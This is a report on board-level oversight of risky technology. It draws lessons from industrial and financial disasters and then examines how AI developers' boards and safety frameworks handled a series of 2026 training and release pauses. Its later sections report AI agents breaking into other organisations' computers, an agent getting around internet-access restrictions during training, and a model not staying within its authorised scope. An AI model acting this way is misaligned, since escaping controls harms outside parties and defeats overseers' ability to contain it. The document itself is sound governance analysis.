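The commission found that after years in which no nuclear plant was known to have hurt a member of the public, the belief that plants were safe enough "grew into a conviction". Engineers and regulators had concentrated on large pipes breaking suddenly, which equipment has to handle automatically, and paid less attention to small leaks, which develop slowly and rely on operators to respond. They also tended to assume that following the regulations made a plant safe.

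The commission described a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised and studied safety problems without resolving them or telling those who most needed to know. It agreed that operators had turned a minor fault into a serious accident, but considered such an accident "eventually inevitable" given their poor training, confusing procedures and badly designed control room. A board can check for closure by picking a few old warnings and asking what management decided about each one and whom it told.

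### INPO and the chief executives

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body that inspects its members' plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still enforces the law, while INPO holds plants to stricter standards set by the industry. The NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* includes INPO's own account of how this works.

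INPO or its international partner visits each plant about every two years, and the inspectors watch operators handle simulated emergencies. They score the plant overall from 1 to 5 and report the results to the utility's chief executive at a final meeting, so plant managers can't decide which findings the chief executive hears. The results also affect the company's insurance premiums. If a company fails to fix a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can raise it with the company's chief executive and then its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership.

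Although most of INPO's directors are chief executives of the companies it inspects, they have a strong reason to be strict with one another, because an accident at one plant can turn the public and regulators against all of them. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an INPO executive says the directors expect INPO to be demanding of their companies. Companies that use AI agents have much less reason to police one another. If a retailer's agent loses thousands of orders, its competitors may gain customers.

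Utility directors have a smaller part in this system. INPO briefs a company's board when the company invites it, and the directors can compare the briefing with what their managers tell them. INPO also teaches courses for directors through Emory University's business school.

American nuclear plants have become much more reliable since 1979. INPO reports that worker accident rates are near record lows and that the median plant can produce more than 93% of its maximum output. It is hard to tell how much of this INPO achieved. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by NEI, the industry's trade association, also credits the utilities' safety culture, a strong regulator and a greater focus on the most important risks.

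In January 2025 INPO wrote that its goal of halving the number of significant equipment and operating failures by 2030 was "proving to be challenging". A year later its executive vice president, Jeff Place, told Gallier that the industry had beaten its target for such failures every year. Both statements may be true, but outsiders lack the figures to check them, because INPO keeps its inspection reports confidential so that staff will speak frankly.

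INPO's inspections have also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the same plant that had the stuck valve in 1977, found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Staff had seen acid deposits on the lid for years.

### BP's refinery at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, urged BP to set up an independent review. BP formed and paid for an 11-member panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state.

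The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, found serious weaknesses at all five of BP's American refineries. It concluded that BP could have identified many of them from earlier incidents, including several at its plant in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000.

BP had reduced its injury rate considerably and mistook this for a sign of good process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. Personal safety concerns hazards such as falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. A refinery can prevent most falls and still have corroded pipes, and major explosions are too rare to show up in a yearly injury rate. A company that judged an AI agent by its rate of small mistakes could similarly misjudge the agent's chance of making an irreversible one.

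BP also combined its refineries' figures before formally reporting them to senior executives, so the reports did not show each refinery's results. Suppose four refineries of equal size have 2% of their safety inspections overdue and a fifth has 30%. Executives who saw only the average, 7.6%, could not tell that one refinery was in trouble. A board that saw only the average error rate across 50 AI agents could miss a dangerous agent just as easily.

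BP's board already had a committee responsible for safety, and management sent it a report every year from 1999 to 2005. The reports identified process-safety risks and described plans to reduce them, but the panel found that BP's system did not establish whether those plans were making the refineries safer. Boeing's safety committee later had a similar problem with reports of unsuccessful efforts to improve the company's factories.

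The panel advised BP to hire an independent monitor who would report to the board for five years, CBS News reported. It also told the board to publish BP's progress, according to Processing Magazine's *BP Acts on Advice of Safety Review Panel*. BP said it would adopt the panel's recommendations, according to Convenience Store News' *Panel Finds Dangerous Conditions BP's US Refineries*. The CSB called for an additional director with expertise in process safety, according to its *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*.

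### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had hired from Transocean. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

A national commission appointed by President Barack Obama reported on the disaster in January 2011. While preparing to leave the well, the crew lowered the pressure inside it to test whether the cement at the bottom would hold back the gas. The pressure should have stayed down, but it rose repeatedly, which suggested a leak. The crew accepted a mistaken explanation for the readings and declared the test a success. They then replaced the heavy drilling fluid in the pipe to the rig with lighter seawater, removing much of the weight holding back the gas.

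Transocean had received a warning four months earlier. In December 2009, gas entered a well under another of its rigs, in the North Sea, after the crew there also replaced heavy fluid with seawater. That crew regained control. Transocean prepared a presentation about the incident, but the commission found that the crew of the Deepwater Horizon had not received it. Babcock & Wilcox had similarly failed to pass on the lesson of Davis-Besse.

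Falling injury rates were again falsely reassuring. Managers from BP and Transocean were visiting the Deepwater Horizon on the day of the explosion, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work.

BP's board had a safety committee throughout this period. It helped little, partly because the Baker Panel had studied only American refineries, so neither the panel's findings nor the monitor's work covered offshore drilling. The decisions about the test also took only a few hours, which left no time for a committee to act. Neither government rules nor written industry standards explained how to carry out or interpret the test. Even without knowing anything about this particular well, the board could have required crews to stop and consult engineers on shore whenever a safety test gave an unexplained result.

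After the disaster, the American government broke up the agency that had both policed offshore safety and collected drilling revenue, and required offshore operators to adopt formal safety management systems. The national commission wanted the industry to create a body like INPO, and warned that the American Petroleum Institute was a poor choice to run it because the institute also lobbied for oil companies. The institute still founded the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011. INPO does not campaign for nuclear power, because doing so could make its inspections less credible.

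BP replaced its chief executive, and its board formed a new committee to oversee the response to the spill. In November 2010 the board appointed Frank Bowman, a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear reactors and served on the Baker Panel. That was more than three years after the CSB asked for a director with expertise in process safety.

### The Flash Crash and the market access rule

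American share prices collapsed for a few minutes on 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, about 9%, then recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the futures market regulator published a joint explanation that September.

US regulators traced much of the May 2010 fall in share prices, known as the Flash Crash, to an investment company's program for selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts tied to share prices. The company had instructed the program to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. Fast automated traders bought some of the contracts and began selling them back and forth to one another. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster, exactly as instructed.

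An automatic circuit breaker at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices stopped falling and soon began to recover, an unusually clear success for a circuit breaker. Researchers still disagree about what caused the crash. In 2015 American prosecutors accused a London trader of contributing to it by placing large orders that he intended to cancel.

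Some shares had briefly traded for a cent each. Exchanges reversed part of the damage by cancelling more than 20,000 trades that had executed at least 60% above or below pre-crash prices. Regulators then introduced circuit breakers for individual shares, and in November 2010 the SEC adopted its market access rule.

Brokers give other traders access to the exchanges, and some had let customers send orders without checking them first, because checks take time. The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to have automatic controls that block obvious errors and orders that exceed preset financial limits. A broker must also review its controls every year, and its chief executive, not its board, must certify that they comply with the rule.

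### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was one of the largest brokers in the United States, handling about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how an error on one computer server ruined the firm in a morning. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The faulty system, SMARS, divided large orders into small ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight was updating it for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August 2012. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the system and did not check whether Power Peg would still stop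 when an order was complete.

Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on SMARS's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. On that server, the reused switch still turned on Power Peg.

From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Staff had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30.

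When trading began, the eighth server kept sending small orders to fill customer orders that it had already completed. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair it while it was still trading. They made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which caused Power Peg to start on those servers too.

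Knight ended up with unwanted positions of $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning. The firm first estimated its loss at $440 million, but the SEC later put it at more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Exchanges cancelled trades in only a handful of stocks, so Knight bore nearly all of the loss. Investors rescued the firm within days, and it merged with another trading firm the following year.

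The Knight account in which the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by roughly $2.5 million a second on average, so a working limit might have stopped the trading almost immediately. Instead, Knight relied on people watching a screen that did not display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the position growing but could not quickly tell where it came from.

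### A rule already in force

Most of the market access rule had applied to Knight for more than a year by then. Before it took effect, compliance staff reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they were sufficient. The staff mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They did not ask what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned.

In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate, which stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule when it should have stated that its controls complied. He did not notice this drafting error. Eight senior employees had signed a report to him with a similar error. Correct wording would have made little difference, because they all believed that Knight was following the rule.

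Knight also had a smaller failure in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault but did not ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders. The SEC criticised it for changing only what would prevent "the exact problem at hand" from happening again. BP had a similar opportunity to look beyond its refineries after Texas City.

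The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of what the error cost the firm. This was the agency's first enforcement action under the rule, so brokers previously had little evidence of how strictly the SEC would apply it. The rule required the right kind of control, but nobody had tested whether Knight's limits could stop an order. A test order just over the limit, like the test payment suggested earlier for the invoice agent, would have shown that they could not.

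In 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity), which sets standards for the computer systems of exchanges and other organisations central to the market. These organisations must test their systems, report serious failures to the SEC and review their compliance every year. The board must receive the annual review, with any response from management, within 60 days after senior managers receive it. Directors therefore get regular information about technology, but it may reach them months after a problem has begun.

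Regulation SCI does not cover ordinary brokers such as Knight. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. At those firms, the chief executive still has the main duty to certify controls on automated trading.

| Failure | Earlier warning | Why people did not act on it | Main reform | Part for boards or chief executives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
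| Three Mile Island, 1979 | The same fault at Davis-Besse | Plants had a good record, and the warning did not reach operators | INPO | Chief executives receive inspection results |
| Texas City, 2005 | Incidents at Grangemouth | Injury rates were improving | New safety programme at BP's American refineries | BP's board receives reports from an independent monitor |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | A similar incident in the North Sea | The lesson did not reach the crew | New regulator and compulsory safety systems | BP's board adds a committee and a safety expert |
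| Flash Crash, 2010 | Concern about brokers sending unchecked orders | Checks slowed trading | Circuit breakers and the market access rule | Brokers' chief executives certify controls |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | A $7.5 million loss in 2011 and 97 emails | Knight fixed only the earlier fault, and nobody used the emails | Regulation SCI, for exchanges but not brokers | Exchanges' boards receive annual reviews |

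### Normalisation of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why organisations get used to warnings. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because rubber seals in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather. Engineers had known for years that hot gas sometimes damaged these seals, damage that the original design did not allow for.

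Vaughan argued that shuttle engineers and managers came to accept damage to the booster seals step by step. When they first found it, they analysed it and decided the seals had enough margin for the shuttle to keep flying. The next flight returned safely, which seemed to confirm their decision. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design. She called this the normalisation of deviance. Nobody had to break a rule or knowingly gamble with the crew's lives, since each decision looked reasonable beside the one before it.

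A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. All 24 shuttle missions before Challenger's last flight had returned safely. If every flight had a 2% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be 62% (0.98²⁴).

Vaughan's account fits Texas City well. The CSB found that operators had overfilled the tower during most of its earlier start-ups without causing an explosion, and the Baker Panel found that staff tolerated serious departures from safe practice at all five refineries. The account fits Knight less well, because staff who never read the 97 emails did not know about the risk and so had not judged it acceptable.

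### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a different explanation in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on Three Mile Island. He argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that have both complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that designers did not expect and operators cannot easily see. Coupling is tight when one event leads quickly to the next, leaving people little time to step in. By "normal" he meant that such accidents result from the nature of the system, not that they happen often.

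Perrow's theory helps explain why warnings look unimportant at the time. Leaving old code on a server, moving a counter and reusing a switch became dangerous only in combination, after a technician missed a server. The attempted repair then spread the fault. Perrow also argued that extra safety devices can make accidents more likely by making a system harder to understand.

The inquiries give less support to Perrow's claim that such accidents are unavoidable. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented Knight's losses. The Kemeny Commission did call an accident like Three Mile Island "eventually inevitable", but it blamed faults that the industry could correct, such as poor training. Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" add that aircraft carrier crews and air traffic controllers manage complex, fast-moving operations with few accidents.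 Perrow's theory is also hard to disprove, because it doesn't predict how often accidents should happen.

Vaughan's and Perrow's explanations suggest different remedies for a board. If the main danger is that people get used to deviations, the board should set limits in advance and have outsiders review every exception. If the danger comes from complexity and speed, stricter reviews may achieve little, and simplifying the system or slowing it down would be better. With a group of AI agents, for example, management could hold large payments for a day or prevent one agent from triggering another.

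### What a list of disasters cannot show

This report selected these cases because they ended badly, so they would look much the same even if most companies handled warnings well. They therefore can't show whether companies usually ignore warnings until disaster forces them to reform.

Suppose companies receive 100 serious warnings, deal properly with 80 and ignore 20, and five of the ignored warnings lead to disasters. A historian who studies only the disasters will find an ignored warning before each one and may conclude that companies never listen, even though they dealt properly with 80% of the warnings. The historian will also miss the 15 ignored warnings that did not lead to disaster, and so will overestimate how often ignoring a warning leads to one.

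Hindsight makes it harder to judge fairly how managers handled warnings. Managers at Babcock & Wilcox presumably received many memos about problems that never caused an accident, so the memo about Davis-Besse probably stood out less then than it does now. A fair test of their judgement would compare all the warnings they received, including those they acted on. Inquiries rarely collect that information, and accidents that companies prevent do not lead to public inquiries.

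A disaster does not always lead to effective reform. BP had another disaster after Texas City, and Silicon Valley Bank failed despite the banking reforms that followed the 2008 crisis. To find out whether reform requires a disaster, researchers would have to look for industries that reformed without one.

Even in these industries, regulators and industry bodies have sometimes acted before a major failure. The SEC proposed the market access rule in January 2010, almost four months before the Flash Crash, so the crash did not inspire the rule, though it may have helped it pass. INPO issued new standards in 2014 after noticing a rise in engineering problems, and it took further steps after emergency shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024. INPO could respond to such small signs partly because it already existed, but the industry had created it after Three Mile Island.

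### The Asilomar conference

The 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, is a stronger example of precaution without a disaster to prompt it. Biologists had recently learned to combine DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after other scientists objected that the bacteria might escape and spread.

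In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on the riskiest experiments until they understood the dangers better. Seven months later, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match precautions to each experiment's estimated risk. Riskier work would require more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They also agreed that scientists should not yet do the most dangerous experiments.

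The National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research, turned these principles into guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safer than scientists had feared.

The pause also met Fisher's condition for a useful delay, because the scientists used the time to learn about the risks and design safeguards. They had good reason to do this before the experiments, since an escaped organism could multiply and might be impossible to recall.

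Asilomar shows that people can restrict a promising technology before it causes a disaster, but the restrictions may not have prevented one, since the experiments might have been harmless anyway. The scientists also had some experience of failure to draw on. They knew that millions of people had received polio vaccine contaminated with the same virus Berg wanted to use, although researchers had not established that the virus harmed them.

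The scientists could also cooperate more easily than most companies can. Fairly few laboratories could do the work, and many depended on the same source of public money, which gave the guidelines force. Few of the scientists had products to sell. The guidelines did not bind private companies, although many followed them voluntarily. A company that delays an AI agent may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, and no single funder can make both wait.

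Even so, a board can impose a similar pause within its own company by withholding an agent's access to irreversible actions for three months and telling management which tests to run. It can then grant access to the actions that pass and continue to require human approval for the others.

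## How the boards of AI developers oversee their systems

Frontier developers have had to decide several times whether to pause their own work, most recently after their agents broke into other organisations' computers. On paper, OpenAI has the strongest board committee for such decisions. It can stop a release, and its chair has testified that the committee formally asked for a delay twice. Most other developers' published safety policies give directors no specific role in these decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training or testing several times in August and September 2026, but neither company appears to have said that a board committee made any of those decisions.

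### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a commercial arm in 2019 to raise money from investors. The nonprofit's directors controlled that arm, and investors could not vote them out. The directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people) benefits humanity.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been consistently candid with them, but gave few details. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, unless the directors resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

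Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm that reviewed the dispute for the new board concluded that trust had broken down but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

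OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but not enough support among staff and investors to make the decision last. Dismissing a chief executive is also a clumsy way to stop a single product. Delaying one release threatens fewer people's jobs and investments, so directors can probably do that more easily.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with chief executive Sam Altman among its members. He left that September. Until then the committee had only made recommendations, but it gained authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (2024). Its chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members then included Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website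 Quora, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US Cyber Command.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, staff write one report on a model's dangerous abilities and another on the planned safeguards. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of employees, which recommends what to do. Executives then decide, and may do so without the panel's input. A board committee can require reports, review the executives' decisions and reverse them.

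In October 2025 OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed the change in return for 20 commitments. Several of them concern safety decisions:

- The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that still controls the company. It can require safeguards or halt a release.
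- The company's directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security.
- The committee's chair sits only on the Foundation's board, but may observe the company's board meetings.
- Within a year, at least one other director had to serve on the Foundation's board alone.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics of the restructuring, examined how well OpenAI had kept these commitments and found some evidence that the committee uses its powers. In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, and that nobody had resisted. The committee had also delayed other models by asking for more data before its final review. Six months earlier, Kolter had declined to tell Fortune (2025) whether the committee had ever held up a release, saying its proceedings were confidential.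 The public learned of the two delays only through the lawsuit and still does not know which models they affected or why.

OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, or explained which decisions count as matters of "safety and security". Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a decision to resume a risky test, such as the one OpenAI's staff made on 7 July 2026, would need the committee's approval.

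The committee is only partly independent. Altman is the only OpenAI employee on either board, but as of September 2026 every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. A committee member who votes to delay a product is usually also a director of the company that will lose money from the delay. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

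The Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment work from 2017 to 2021, to its board and to the committee. He will be a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation, so his appointment appears to meet the commitment to a second Foundation-only director. Christiano also advises the American government centre that evaluates frontier models, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He has the technical knowledge to question a safety report, which many of the directors interviewed for *Inexpert Supervision* lacked.

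Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have any staff of their own, although OpenAI promised the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs. The committee must therefore rely heavily on OpenAI's employees. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

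### Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no nonprofit controls it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, holds special shares that let it elect a majority of the company's directors. Christiano was one of the first trustees. The directors the trustees have chosen include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Two of the company's founders, chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, also sit on the board. The Trust's independence is limited because a large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent.

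Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the May 2025 version. Under it, the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was safe enough to release. They had to share their decision and the supporting reports with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but did not need either's approval. Staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously to the officer, and a complaint about the officer could go to a director.

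That version also committed Anthropic to pausing the training of more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic might lower its requirements if a competitor developed a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would consider a pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

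Anthropic argues for the change on the grounds that if a careful company stops alone, a careless one may take the lead. That concern is reasonable, but the change gives directors a weaker rule. A board can check whether a model has passed a danger threshold without adequate safeguards. It is much harder to establish how far behind competitors are, and executives who want to continue have a reason to believe those competitors are close. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure their risks against one another's could lower their standards together.

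The old policy allowed changes only if the board approved them after consulting the Trust. The Trust could advise against dropping the pledge, but if the board ignored that advice, the Trust's only strong response would have been to replace directors.

### Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI

Any board can legally stop a release, because executives work under its direction. To use that power, directors need to hear about the danger in time and have some protection from a shareholder who could replace them.

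Most directors of Alphabet, which owns Google, are independent, but its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, sit on the board and hold just over half of the shareholder votes. Google DeepMind's safety framework assigns reviews of the framework to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them, so they could be directors, managers or both. In 2024 Alphabet's shareholders rejected a proposal to add AI to the duties of its audit and compliance committee.

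Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, chairs its board and controls most of the votes. In its framework, Meta mentions a leadership team for decisions on dangerous models and commits to stopping development if safeguards fail. However, the commitment applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" one of the disasters on Meta's list, so it might not apply if a competitor's model already made the same disaster possible. Meta has experience with a specialised board committee, because its 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required an independent one for privacy.

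No single shareholder controls Nvidia, so its directors are in a better position to resist its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The company mainly sells the chips that other developers use, but also trains its own models. Its framework gives unnamed risk-management teams authority to intervene and commits the company to regular safety drills, but doesn't describe what the board would learn from them.

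Musk founded xAI, and SpaceX, the rocket company he controls, bought it in February 2026. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, where the law presumes that directors act in good faith. Under xAI's framework, the company "may temporarily fully shut down" a system whose risks are "material and unjustifiable", but is not required to. The framework does not provide for regular risk reports to senior managers or the board. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the evaluation results it had promised to share.

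### Scores for twelve safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria adapted from the risk-management proposal by Campos and colleagues described earlier. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk, and these four areas have equal weight. On each criterion, a company gets 0% if its framework does not mention the practice, 10% for a bare reference, 25% for limited information, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, 75% for substantial detail, 90% for a comprehensive description and 100% for an exemplary one.

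Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored above 25% on the measure of whether a company has a board risk committee. Anthropic scored 25% on that measure because its board received safety reports but had no such committee. The other nine companies scored 10% or less.

| Company | Overall | Board risk committee | Executive risk officer | Internal audit |
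|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% or less | 0% | 10% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% or less | 0% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

Naver shares the top score for its board committee but ranks 11th of 12 overall. It says its board or risk committee makes the final decision on a risky model, but its framework includes little of the testing and auditing that directors would need to make that decision. Silicon Valley Bank's directors similarly had a risk committee but poor information.

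The banking studies found better results for powerful risk officers than for committees, and Anthropic is the only company in the table with a comparable executive. But a bank's risk officer is most useful when someone else wants to take the risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer also approves training and release decisions, so it is unclear whether the officer makes those decisions or checks them.

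These scores measure published promises, so good private controls do not raise the score of a company with a vague document, and a company that ignores a detailed document still scores well. The scoring also involves judgement, which could be biased by the researchers' links to SaferAI. Several of them work for the organisation, whose proposal supplied the criteria, and it helped to write the framework of one of the 12 companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates. The researchers disclose these links and publish their reasons for each score, so readers can check the reasoning. Anthropic's score does not reflect its February 2026 policy.

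The gap between typical and best practice was largest in governance. The median score was 20%, while a company that copied the best governance provision from each of its competitors would score 75%. Developers can borrow board committees, risk officers and internal audits from banking, but they still have to invent some other safeguards, such as a reliable method of showing that an agent will stay under control.

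### Five choices in designing an oversight body

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes five choices in setting up a body to reduce the risks of a developer's AI: the body's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and its resources. These choices make it easier to compare OpenAI's committee with Anthropic's Trust.

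| Choice | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Oversees safety and security in developing and releasing models | Elects directors and advises on changes to the safety policy |
| Legal structure | Committee of the controlling nonprofit's board | Separate trust that holds special shares |
| Members | Foundation directors, most of whom are also on the company's board | Trustees with no financial stake |
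| Binding decisions | Can halt a release | Cannot halt a release, but can change the board |
| Resources | Can demand reports, but has no known staff of its own | Received the same safety reports as the board under the 2025 policy |

OpenAI's arrangement is better suited to stopping a particular model, since replacing directors would usually take too long. Anthropic's trustees are further removed from the company's business and so have less reason to favour a profitable release. A developer could combine the two by giving a body like the Trust the right to delay releases for a fixed period. This would cause more delays, some of them mistaken.

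The choices also depend on one another. A body needs information to make good use of binding authority, and without that authority it may achieve nothing because executives can ignore it. Objections to a body's members can end it before it starts work. In 2019 Google cancelled an outside AI ethics council just over a week after announcing it, because employees and others objected to some of its members.

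### Who decided the pauses of 2026

The decisions that followed the Hugging Face attack are a practical test of these arrangements.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Internal work that did not meet stricter security rules for its coming model, Astra |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models, for two weeks |
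| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and some riskier training, for several weeks |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Most other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

The first pause came after OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, the company told Axios (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Forlini linked the August training pause to the Hugging Face attack (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). The Press Trust of India reported that the September pause came after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay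 within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These pauses disrupted the companies' work. OpenAI moved staff from research to security and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer than the two weeks. The companies were evidently willing to slow down at times, even without a law requiring it.

Public accounts attribute the decisions to the companies and do not appear to identify the people who made them. OpenAI's long post about its pause on 26 August did not mention the board or its committee. The committee's only documented role in these events is overseeing OpenAI's review of the attack, a role that a spokesperson mentioned in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). According to Not For Private Gain, it is unknown whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures of OpenAI's sandboxes. There is also no public account of Anthropic's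 board or Trust taking part in the company's pauses.

The committee may have been closely involved, since Kolter's testimony shows that it can act without the public knowing. Or executives may have made every decision and told the directors afterwards. Either would be consistent with what the companies have published.

Directors could let many people stop a training run, while reserving the right to approve its restart after a serious incident. Staff can stop a run within minutes and usually restart it later with little lost except time. Restarting is riskier, because an agent that escapes again may do irreversible harm.

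OpenAI has adopted part of this approach. It promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a problem, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. When its monitoring software raises one of the most severe alerts, on-call staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. After the alert of 27 June, by contrast, on-call staff had decided that the test could continue. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether any restart needs the committee's approval.

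The largest training run resumed on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, the first model to do so. This means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under the framework, OpenAI was supposed to specify safeguards before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025 and was improvising. OpenAI had promised on 18 August to update it, and had listed several safeguards for Astra, including isolated test environments and stronger protection for the model's files. But directors can't easily hold executives to the standard while the executives are still writing it.

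### The White House accord

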